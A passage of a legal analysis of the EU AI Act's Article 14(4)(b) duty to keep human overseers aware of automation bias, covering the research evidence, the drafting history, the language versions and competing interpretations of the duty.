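# The automation-bias awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act

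## What is automation bias, and where does the AI Act deal with it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when the output is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, where computers monitor instruments and recommend actions to pilots. They later found it in medicine, where software analyses scans and suggests diagnoses to doctors, who make the final decision. It matters to lawmakers because a common way to address the risks of artificial intelligence is to put a person in charge of the system, which offers little protection if that person simply agrees with the output.

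The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that governs AI systems across the EU, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14(4)(b) sets out the awareness duty, which requires anyone supplying an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk to do so in a way that lets the people overseeing it remain aware of this bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The duty is already law but does not apply before 2 December 2027.

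### Errors, complacency and trust

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research project for NASA, uses the terms "omission error" and "commission error" for the two main ways automation bias does damage. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine because no warning lit up. A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong advice from the system, either without looking at other evidence or in spite of it, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning.

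Over-reliance means accepting output that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting output that one should have accepted. Psychologists call a tendency towards under-reliance algorithm aversion, which Laux and Ruschemeier describe as trusting an algorithm's opinion less than a human's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Under-reliance can make decisions less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 reached a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians rejecting correct suggestions may explain some of the gap between the model's score and that of the physicians who used it, but the trial did not test why it arose.

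Complacency is closely related to automation bias. It means monitoring too little, as when a person stops looking at the gauges, the scan or the file, whereas automation bias concerns what the person then does with the system's output. The two are hard to separate because poor monitoring leads directly to omission errors, and because psychologists, as Laux and Ruschemeier report, treat automation bias itself mostly as a matter of misplaced attention. But a person can look at all the evidence and still defer to the machine. Skitka considered it an open question whether people who make commission errors fail to look up the contrary information or see it and discount it, and designed several studies around that question. The answer affects the choice of remedy, since a reminder to look can only help people who are not looking.

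Relying on an AI system is often justified. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist who gave weight to that system's flags was right to do so, even if one of them turned out to be false. Trust is justified when it fits how reliable the system is and how easily the person could check it. It becomes bias when people skip or override an available check that the situation called for.

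### Why bias needs a baseline

Suppose a radiologist sees a wrong suggestion from the software and gives the same wrong answer. The software may have misled her, or the case may be so hard that she would have got it wrong alone. It is impossible to tell which from one case, or even from a hundred, if she had the software's advice in all of them. Telling them apart requires knowing how often the same or similar people make the same error without the advice. Subtracting that rate from the error rate with wrong advice gives the share that the advice explains.

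Some researchers define automation bias without that subtraction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainee doctors in breast imaging, classes any response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This definition counts trainees as biased even if they would have made the same mistake without the AI's suggestion.

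Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran a cleaner comparison with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA gives the design and the counts. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when a pointer on any of four gauges entered a red zone, and another when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Each student flew eight runs of a little over eight minutes, with 100 of these events in all.

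Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The experimenters told this group that the aid was highly reliable but could miss events or give faulty advice. They told all the students that the gauges were always accurate, so the students knew they could find the correct answer on the screen every time.

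Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events on the same gauges, so the difference of 38 percentage points is the effect of having the aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published paper, gives the same percentages. Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%.

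The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one student followed none. The 65% figure has no baseline because, according to Skitka, a commission error is logically possible only where there is an aid to obey, so the unaided group could not make one. Nobody measured how often unaided students pressed the button for a gauge in its normal range, but they had little reason to do so, and the true baseline was probably close to zero.

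The aid did more good than harm overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated its reliability, guessing afterwards that about 82% of its instructions had been correct, when 94% were. They still made errors by following it, which does not fit well with the idea that people over-rely on a system because they overrate it.

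Pilots did no better than the students on the simplified simulator. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. As a rough baseline, a study by other researchers found that 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

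### Evidence from radiologists

The best-known recent experiment with professionals is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a German and Dutch study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard system for categorising findings in breast images. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

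When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that were too alarming. Experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it, although the very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal.

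The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists may overstate the harm done by wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings with right and wrong advice but reported none without advice. If right suggestions raised the radiologists' accuracy above its normal level, part of the drop reflects the loss of that help. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. Although the experiment is good evidence that radiologists of every level are susceptible to automation bias, it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

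In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 of its false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on those images when readers used the AI, which fits the idea that people search less where the system has marked nothing.

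The result was the opposite for false alarms. The radiologists correctly cleared only 21% of these cancer-free cases when reading alone, but 39% when the AI wrongly marked them as suspicious. Evidently these images look suspicious to people as well. Counting each agreement with a false alarm as automation bias would have meant blaming the AI for errors in about 61% of the readings, even though the radiologists made more errors without it.

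Both results are open to doubt, though, because all ten readers did the unaided round first. The changes are what one would expect if the readers had simply become less inclined to call anything suspicious by the second round. Ruling this out would have required half the readers to start with the AI. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the paper's recommendation that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since human readers may dismiss false alarms.

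In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI annotations. False alarms from the AI made inexperienced readers far more likely to suspect an aneurysm and moderately experienced readers slightly more likely, but did not change how often very experienced readers suspected one. Each group gave only 30 readings per figure, so the difference between the very experienced readers' result and that of the 2023 mammography experiment may be due to chance.

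The table turns the published accuracy figures into error rates, so that the subtraction is visible where the researchers made it possible.

| Study and participants | Error | Without advice | With a wrong or missing flag | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Missed an event that the aid did not announce | 3% | 41% | +38 |
| Skitka, students | Followed a wrong instruction | Not measured | 65% | Unknown |
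| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists from least to most experienced | Chose a wrong category after a wrong suggestion | Not reported | 80%, 75%, 55% | Unknown |
| Taib and colleagues, screening readers | Missed a cancer that the AI had missed | 29% | 61% | +32 |
| Taib and colleagues, screening readers | Called a cancer-free case suspicious after a false alarm | 79% | 61% | −18 |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced readers | Did not rate a scan as unremarkable after a false alarm | 37% | 77% | +40 |
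| Aneurysm study, moderately experienced readers | The same | 40% | 53% | +13 |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced readers | The same | 37% | 37% | 0 |

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, whether or not it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as the work of an AI system or of a human expert, and lost about as much accuracy in both cases. Sánchez also finds that large randomised trials support the benefits of AI assistance in detection tasks, while the evidence of harm comes from small or simulated studies. Few trials set out to look for harm, so this imbalance is weak evidence of how common harm is.

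### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems and leaves the least risky alone. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier report a European Commission estimate that these make up 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a product regulated under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, if the product must go through an independent conformity assessment. Software that reads mammograms will typically fall into this group because the listed laws cover medical devices. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment, credit, asylum and criminal justice.

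Three roles matter for the awareness duty, and software that ranks job applicants can illustrate them. The company that develops the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. A body that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The employer who uses the software in its business is the deployer. The recruiter the employer assigns to monitor the rankings is the overseer, this report's term for what the Act calls "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

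Human oversight is one of the product requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The others concern risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, information for deployers, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The information for deployers includes the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires the provider to supply. A provider must meet all these requirements before putting the system on the market.

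*Article 14*, in the consolidated text of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph lists five things overseers must be able to do. The second is to remain aware of automation bias. The others are to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

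Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not mention automation bias. The Act therefore places the explicit duty on automation bias on the provider, although any bias will occur later, while the deployer is using the system.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to take effect in stages. The high-risk requirements were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed both dates. It began as the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

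The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026, and its footnotes put the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date. The regulation's dates are more reliable because they come from the text in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The amendment was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms. That was less than a week before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

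The high-risk requirements, including the awareness duty, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The maker of the applicant-ranking software therefore has 16 months more than the original Act allowed, and the maker of the mammography software has 12 months more.

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that spell out how to meet a legal requirement. Once the Official Journal has published the reference of such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for a set on high-risk AI in May 2023, but they missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 they had produced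 only one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, so a provider preparing for December 2027 has no harmonised standard on human oversight to work from.

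## What does Article 14(4)(b) say, and where does its wording come from?

Providers have no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow, so they have to work from the Act's own wording. In the European Commission's online edition, the awareness duty is split between the opening words of Article 14(4) and point (b). Under the opening words, which apply to all five things that overseers must be able to do, the system "shall be provided to the deployer in such a way" that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do them. Point (b) requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. It applies "in particular" to systems that supply information or recommendations for decisions that people take.

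### What each phrase requires

The words "provided to the deployer in such a way" mean that the provider is judged as of the handover. For the applicant-ranking software, the test is whether the package the employer received could keep a recruiter alert. Whether one recruiter was alert on one afternoon is at most evidence about that package. The phrase also covers more than documents, because the way a company supplies software includes the default settings and the order in which the screens show information. The first paragraph of Article 14 expressly mentions "human-machine interface tools".

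"Enabled" requires more than "informed" would, but it does not require the provider to guarantee anyone's state of mind or prescribe a particular check. Lawmakers did prescribe one in the next paragraph, Article 14(5). Under that paragraph, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as software that picks faces out of camera footage, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. Whether a written notice is enough to "enable" anyone is disputed, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is not.

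Paragraph 4 uses the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" without saying what the effort should be proportionate to. Paragraph 3 ties oversight measures to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and it makes sense to apply the same criteria here. On that reading, software that ranks hundreds of applicants a day for a single recruiter calls for more effort than a safety component that shuts down a machine by itself and rarely requires a human decision. The provider first judges how much more is needed, and an authority can review that judgment later.

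"Remain" makes the duty last as long as the system is in use. A training session in a recruiter's first week may have little effect by the sixth month. "Aware" is harder to interpret because the clause does not specify what the overseer should have in mind. It could be that people in general over-rely on machines, that the overseer is personally susceptible, or that the overseer is about to agree with the system on a particular file without having checked it. "Possible tendency" does not settle the matter, since the clause does not specify whose tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier take it to be the overseer's own.

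The choice matters because only the last of these would directly stop an error. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message had the general knowledge, but it did not help them when the message appeared.

The word "possible" means that the duty applies even without proof that anyone over-relies on the particular system, so a provider cannot avoid it by arguing that its customers are all experienced.

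The clause describes the bias as "automatically relying or over-relying", which is broader than what most experiments measure. Experimenters usually count how many wrong outputs people accept. On a plain reading, the clause also covers a radiologist who accepts every flag without looking at the image, even on a day when every flag is correct.

The wording may also be too narrow, because it refers to reliance on "output", whereas omission errors follow from a missing warning. The students in Skitka's study missed events that their aid failed to announce, and it is slightly odd to call this relying on output. Mammography software presents little difficulty, since an image without marks is itself a result, but an alarm that does not sound fits the wording less easily. Omission errors should still fall under the clause, because the Act's definition of an AI system counts predictions as output,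 and a silent alarm amounts to a prediction that nothing is wrong. The purpose of Article 14 also supports this reading. However, a provider who reads the clause literally could easily write instructions that warn only about bad advice.

The words "in particular" in the last phrase mean that the clause mainly targets decision-support software but also covers systems that act on their own.

### The German, French and Spanish texts

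EU legislation has 24 equally authentic official language versions. The EU's Court of Justice held in *CILFIT* (1982) that interpreting an EU provision involves comparing the language versions. Where they diverge, the court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules (*Bouchereau*, 1977). A provider who reads only the English text could therefore misjudge the duty.

The German and French wording in the table comes from the final text of the Act in those languages, as issued by the Council of the European Union (2024). The Spanish comes from a guide to human oversight that reproduces the whole article, published by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency.

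| English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| are enabled | "in der Lage sind" (are able) | "ont la possibilité" (have the possibility) | "puedan" (can) |
| as appropriate and proportionate | "angemessen und verhältnismäßig" (appropriately and proportionately) | "dans la mesure où cela est approprié et proportionné" (in so far as this is appropriate and proportionate) | "según proceda y de manera proporcionada" (as applicable and in a proportionate way) |
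| to remain aware | "bewusst zu bleiben" (to remain aware) | "d'avoir conscience" (to be aware) | "ser conscientes" (be aware) |
| relying or over-relying | "Vertrauen" (trust), automatic or excessive | "se fier" (to trust or rely on), automatically or excessively | "confiar" (to trust), automatically or in excess |

The German text keeps "remain", while the French and Spanish texts drop it. A court that followed *Bouchereau* would probably still read the French and Spanish texts as requiring lasting awareness. In all four languages, the first paragraph of Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively during the period in which it is in use, and paragraph 4 exists to implement that requirement. Awareness that wears off after training does not support oversight later in that period. The missing word is therefore weak support for an argument that overseers need to be aware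 only once, such as when they finish training.

The difference over proportionality could matter more in practice. The French "dans la mesure où" can be read as a condition, in which case a provider might not have to take any awareness measures where they would be disproportionate. The corresponding words in German describe how overseers are able to do the five things, which suggests that the duty always exists and varies only in intensity. The English is compatible with either reading. The German reading fits the rest of the article better, because paragraph 3 scales the oversight measures to the risk but does not remove them.

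The table also shows a shift from behaviour to attitude. The English "relying" is something people do, the German "Vertrauen" is something they feel, and the French and Spanish verbs can mean either. Psychologists distinguish the two for good reason, since people can over-rely on an aid without overrating it, as Skitka's students did. If the clause were about trust alone, a provider could comply by telling overseers how often the system fails, which would not have protected those students any better. The English wording matches the research more closely. All four versions also give their own language's term for "automation bias" in brackets, which supports reading the other three in line with the English.

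### From a checklist to the Commission's proposal

Concern about over-reliance on AI entered EU policy through a voluntary checklist. The Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, and the group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 ended with a trial list of questions for organisations to ask themselves, including whether they had taken safeguards to prevent overconfidence in, or over-reliance on, an AI system used in work processes. In its revised list of July 2020, also voluntary, the group asked whether the system could affect human autonomy by making users over-rely on it, and whether the organisation had procedures to avoid this.

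The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act identifies the expert group's guidelines as the basis for the high-risk requirements, so the idea most likely came from the checklists. The wording came from somewhere else, because the checklists covered preventing over-reliance, while the proposal required only awareness of it. On its face, the binding rule is less demanding than the voluntary checklists.

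Laux and Ruschemeier trace the clause to the Commission draft of 21 April 2021 and find almost no explanation for it. The proposal noted that the Council had called for more effort against the risk of bias in October 2020, but only in general terms. Two of the draft's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons, also mentioned bias but gave no examples of automation bias. Recital 73 of the final Act, on human oversight, does not mention automation bias either. An early article on the draft, *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI*, already described point (b) as a "seemingly small requirement" that would be difficult to comply with.

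Laux and Ruschemeier quote one fuller passage from what they call the Parliament's opinion. It warns that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and says that a human in the loop is not feasible in all cases. It also refers to experiments in which AI systems gained more autonomy than their designers had intended, while the people involved lost chances to practise their skills. The passage concludes that high-risk systems need safety by design and oversight based on appropriate training "in order to overcome such automation bias". They give no date for the passage, and a reader could easily take it for the source of the clause.

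The dates rule that out, because the passage is paragraph 57 of a report on AI in the digital age that a special committee of the European Parliament (2022) published in April 2022, about twelve months after the proposal. Even the committee's first draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021. On 3 May 2022, the full Parliament adopted a resolution based on the report by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's legislative database entry, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022). The resolution was non-binding and separate from the process of passing the Act.

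The passage is still evidence of what members of the Parliament understood by automation bias a year before they settled their position on the Act. They wanted design and training that would overcome the bias, while the Act they later agreed to requires awareness of it.

### What the legislators changed

The Council and the Parliament made few changes to the clause itself but altered the words around it. The Commission's proposal required the oversight "measures" to enable overseers, "as appropriate to the circumstances", to remain aware of automation bias, and it left some of those measures for the deployer to carry out. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 added the reference to proportionality and introduced the present wording, which requires the system to be provided to its user in a way that enables overseers to remain aware. This wording ties the awareness duty more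 closely to what the provider delivers.

The Parliament's June 2023 position concentrated on the overseers and would have required them to have sufficient AI literacy, support and authority. Article 26(2) now places a version of that requirement on deployers. Negotiators also softened the neighbouring point (a). The proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the Act calls for them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Point (b) kept its 2021 wording, apart from a "to" added to fit the paragraph's new opening. It may have survived because everyone was content with it, or because nobody thought it demanding enough to dispute.

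The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14(4)(b). The Commission's online edition shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 and labels passages that the Digital Omnibus added or amended. Article 14 has no such label, so the delay affects only when the awareness duty starts to apply.

### Why does the Act name only this bias?

Overseers are prone to many biases besides automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier mention confirmation bias (favouring evidence for existing beliefs), availability bias (judging by whatever comes most easily to mind) and algorithm aversion. In an experiment described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy research unit, an AI system designed to be fair reduced gender bias in people's decisions, but their existing prejudices still influenced the outcome. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.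 So even a recruiter who understands automation bias can reject a woman whom the software rightly ranked first.

Laux and Ruschemeier call the choice of a single bias somewhat arbitrary, and no drafting document explains it. One possible rationale is that the AI Act is largely a product-safety law, and such laws deal with the risks that a product brings with it. Automation bias is such a risk because it cannot occur without a machine, whereas a recruiter's prejudice exists without any software and equality law already covers it.

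There is also a legal reason to single it out. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, a chapter for legal practitioners, point out that the law often gives discretion to particular people. An official who defers too much to an AI system either narrows that discretion improperly or hands it to something with no authority to exercise it. On this view, the official does wrong even if the system's answer is right. AESIA reads the clause similarly in its guide. It groups point (b) with the powers to override and stop the system, and summarises all three as being aware of one's autonomy over the system.

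Neither rationale explains why the Act leaves out algorithm aversion, which, like automation bias, can occur only when a machine is involved. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes rather than let decisions drift to AI systems, and so treated wrongly rejecting a system's recommendation as less serious than wrongly following it. Point (d) fits this reading because it protects the overseer's power to disregard or reverse an output, and no point in the list addresses overseers who wrongly reject one. Points (a) and (c) fit it less well. Point (a) covers the system's capacities as well as its limitations, and point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. Someone who understands how accurate a system is has less reason to distrust it. The clause does favour rejecting outputs, but the claim that lawmakers chose this deliberately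 is an inference, and Laux and Ruschemeier present it as one.

One objection is that rejecting good advice also hurts people. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga describe doctors who give worse care because they resist a diagnostic tool proven to be accurate, and hiring managers who unintentionally discriminate because they think they are better recruiters than the software and overrule it. Both examples are hypothetical. Some invented figures illustrate how large the harm could be.

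Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. An overseer who accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones makes 50 errors. A second overseer, who catches all 100 wrong outputs but also rejects one in ten of the correct ones, makes 90. At this level of accuracy, each percentage point of wrongful rejection produces nine times as many errors as a percentage point of wrongful acceptance, because there are nine times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. At 99% accuracy the ratio is 99 to one. A general habit of distrust therefore causes more errors as the system becomes more accurate. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, which a law about fundamental rights need not do. Wrongly refusing someone asylum is far worse than wrongly inviting someone to a job interview. That is a reason to consider the stakes of each use, but the clause does not distinguish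 between the two directions of error on that basis.

The one-sided wording can also distort a provider's incentives. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider might meet the duty by adding warnings that the system's results may be unreliable, which nudges overseers towards rejecting them. The provider would protect itself with little effort, while the deployer and the people subject to the decisions would suffer from the extra errors.

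Naming algorithm aversion alongside automation bias in Article 14(4)(b) would have been risky. As Poama and Fosch-Villaronga note, distrust of an algorithm is sometimes justified, for example when decision-makers have evidence that it performs badly. A legal duty to make overseers aware of their distrust would have given vendors a respectable reason to urge customers to accept their products' advice. Laux and Ruschemeier propose a better solution, which is for harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on human–AI interaction as a whole, so that providers must deal with whichever biases matter for a given system. Providers can already do this under points (a) and (c) by telling overseers where the system tends to be wrong and where it tends to outperform them, which is more useful than a general call for suspicion.

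### How other legal instruments deal with it

Laux and Ruschemeier claim novelty for the clause only within EU law, where they also know of no other duty to make people aware of their own cognitive biases. The nearest parallel they offer is a set of proposals, mostly for American courts, to remind decision-makers of implicit racial and gender bias through prompts in their work software. They do not claim that statutes outside the EU never name automation bias.

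Earlier EU laws also place a person between a computer's output and a decision, but they do not cover that person's psychology. The 2016 directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines pass to police, requires individual review by non-automated means of every match from automated screening. It does not address the possibility that the reviewer will simply confirm the match.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer. With exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when they decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, Article 22 applies if the automated score was decisive for the final decision, even if a person at the bank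 could have decided otherwise. A loan officer could be fully aware of automation bias but follow the score every time, and the decisions would still count as automated. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the awareness duty does not take a decision outside Article 22. The GDPR test may offer more protection to someone refused a loan, because it does not depend on what the loan officer was aware of.

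The best-known document outside the EU to name automation bias is memorandum M-24-10, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024 on US federal agencies' use of AI. It defined automation bias as a tendency to favour automated suggestions unduly and to ignore, or fail to look for, contradictory information. For AI uses that affect rights or safety, it required agencies to train and assess operators so that they could combat problems such as automation bias.

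Memorandum M-24-10 was in some ways more demanding than the EU clause. Its definition included the failure to look for contrary evidence, which the EU clause only implies, and it called for training to counter the bias, not just awareness of it. It also gave the task to the agencies using the AI rather than to the provider. But it bound only federal agencies, and the next administration could withdraw it without a vote in Congress. That administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum still requires agencies to train the people who operate "high-impact" AI to interpret and act on its output and manage the risks. Removing the EU clause, by contrast, would take a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council.

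## Does a written warning satisfy the duty?

The easiest way to respond to the awareness duty is to add a warning to the instructions for use. The maker of the applicant-ranking software could write that people tend to over-rely on automated rankings, advise recruiters to check each one, and do nothing more. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do this. A warning alone is probably not enough, mainly because of the provisions around Article 14(4)(b) rather than the clause itself.

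There are three ways to read the clause. On the notice reading, the provider only has to tell overseers that automation bias exists. On the design reading, the provider has to build the system so that overseers stay aware of the bias while they work. On the effectiveness reading, which Laux and Ruschemeier defend, the provider's measures have to make the bias less likely in practice.

### The case for a notice

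The notice reading gives "enabled" and "aware" their ordinary meanings. A recruiter who has read about automation bias and can recall it is aware of it, and the provider who supplied the text has enabled that awareness. Article 14(5) lends this reading some support. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, that paragraph requires measures that "ensure" that two people verify a biometric match, whereas paragraph 4 uses only "enabled". The difference suggests that lawmakers would have used "ensure" in paragraph 4 if they had wanted to guarantee awareness.

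It also seems unfair to hold a provider responsible for a recruiter who stops checking the system's output because her employer has doubled her caseload. The causes of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier collect from the psychological literature include tiredness, conscientiousness, workload, training, accountability for outcomes and the social environment. A provider controls the system's design, the interface and the content of the instructions, but few of these causes.

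The notice reading gives the clause very little effect. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must already describe the oversight measures and any foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. If a warning in the instructions were enough, lawmakers could have added automation bias to that list. Instead, they put it in an article about how providers design and supply the system. The EU's Court of Justice generally prefers an interpretation that gives a provision practical effect. The clause would still have some effect under the notice reading, because Article 13 does not mention automation bias and the clause would make it a compulsory topic in the instructions. But that reading does not account for the word "remain".

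### Awareness during use

The design reading preserves the full meaning of "remain". It also fits Article 14(1), which requires providers to design the system for oversight during the whole period of use. Recital 73 also supports this reading, since it calls for high-risk systems to include, as appropriate, mechanisms that guide and inform overseers in deciding whether, when and how to intervene. A page in a manual is hardly a mechanism in the system, but a message that appears after a recruiter has accepted forty rankings without opening an application would be.

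The recital cannot support the argument alone, because the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force. A recital can therefore help to interpret an open phrase but cannot add a duty that the articles lack. And since Article 14(3) allows oversight measures that the deployer carries out, a provider could leave the interface unchanged and give the deployer a plan for refresher training every three months. That plan would be more than a notice, but it would not be design in the ordinary sense.

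A deeper problem is that the design reading gives no criterion for when a reminder has worked. Suppose the ranking software shows a banner about automation bias on every screen, and recruiters dismiss it 200 times a day without reading it. If showing the banner is enough, the design reading differs from the notice reading only in requiring more notices. If the recruiters must be aware of the bias, someone has to check whether they are, so the design reading also requires a test of effectiveness.

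### The argument for effectiveness

Laux and Ruschemeier rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). Because paragraph 4 implements the paragraphs before it, they treat effectiveness as the legal standard for the awareness duty too. In their view, that standard would be meaningless if a provider never found out whether its measures raise awareness. They also argue that awareness is meant to reduce the bias, so if it doesn't, the provider must adopt proportionate, evidence-based measures that do. Paragraph 2's aim of reducing risk supports their argument, since awareness that never changes a decision doesn't reduce risk.

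The step from awareness to reduced bias is the weakest, because the clause names only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier concede that the wording is weak and suggest that it may reflect how unsettled the science of remedies still is. They also say it is unclear whether lawmakers considered awareness an adequate remedy. They complain that the Act unnecessarily limits measures against automation bias to raising awareness, a complaint that a provider could quote in its own defence.

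The reading that point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias is tenable if the duty to reduce that bias comes from Article 14(1). A provider whose overseers understand automation bias but still follow every ranking would then comply with point (b) but breach Article 14(1). This makes little difference to the provider's legal exposure, since Article 16 obliges it to meet both requirements and the same fines apply. It matters more for the choice of measures, because a design that makes recruiters check more carefully without making them more aware of their bias would count towards Article 14(1) but might not count towards point (b).

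Even paragraph 1 requires less than Laux and Ruschemeier take from it. It requires only that people "can" effectively oversee the system, and paragraph 2 states an aim. Neither makes the provider answerable for each recruiter's conduct. The Act also doesn't specify how much automation bias is too much, which is a serious gap in a rule backed by substantial fines. A weaker version of their reading therefore best fits Article 14 as a whole. Under that version, the provider needs good evidence before release that typical overseers, working in the conditions it expects, can notice and correct the system's errors with the help the provider gives them.

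The Act's testing rules support this version. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to test high-risk systems before release to ensure that they comply with all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The provider has to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, and could hardly test a paragraph in a manual against such a threshold without observing what people do after reading it. Testing the software alone could not establish compliance with Article 14, which is about what people can do with a system, even if Article 9 concerns tests of systems rather than of people.

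The table applies the three readings to different versions of the ranking software. The effectiveness column uses the weaker version.

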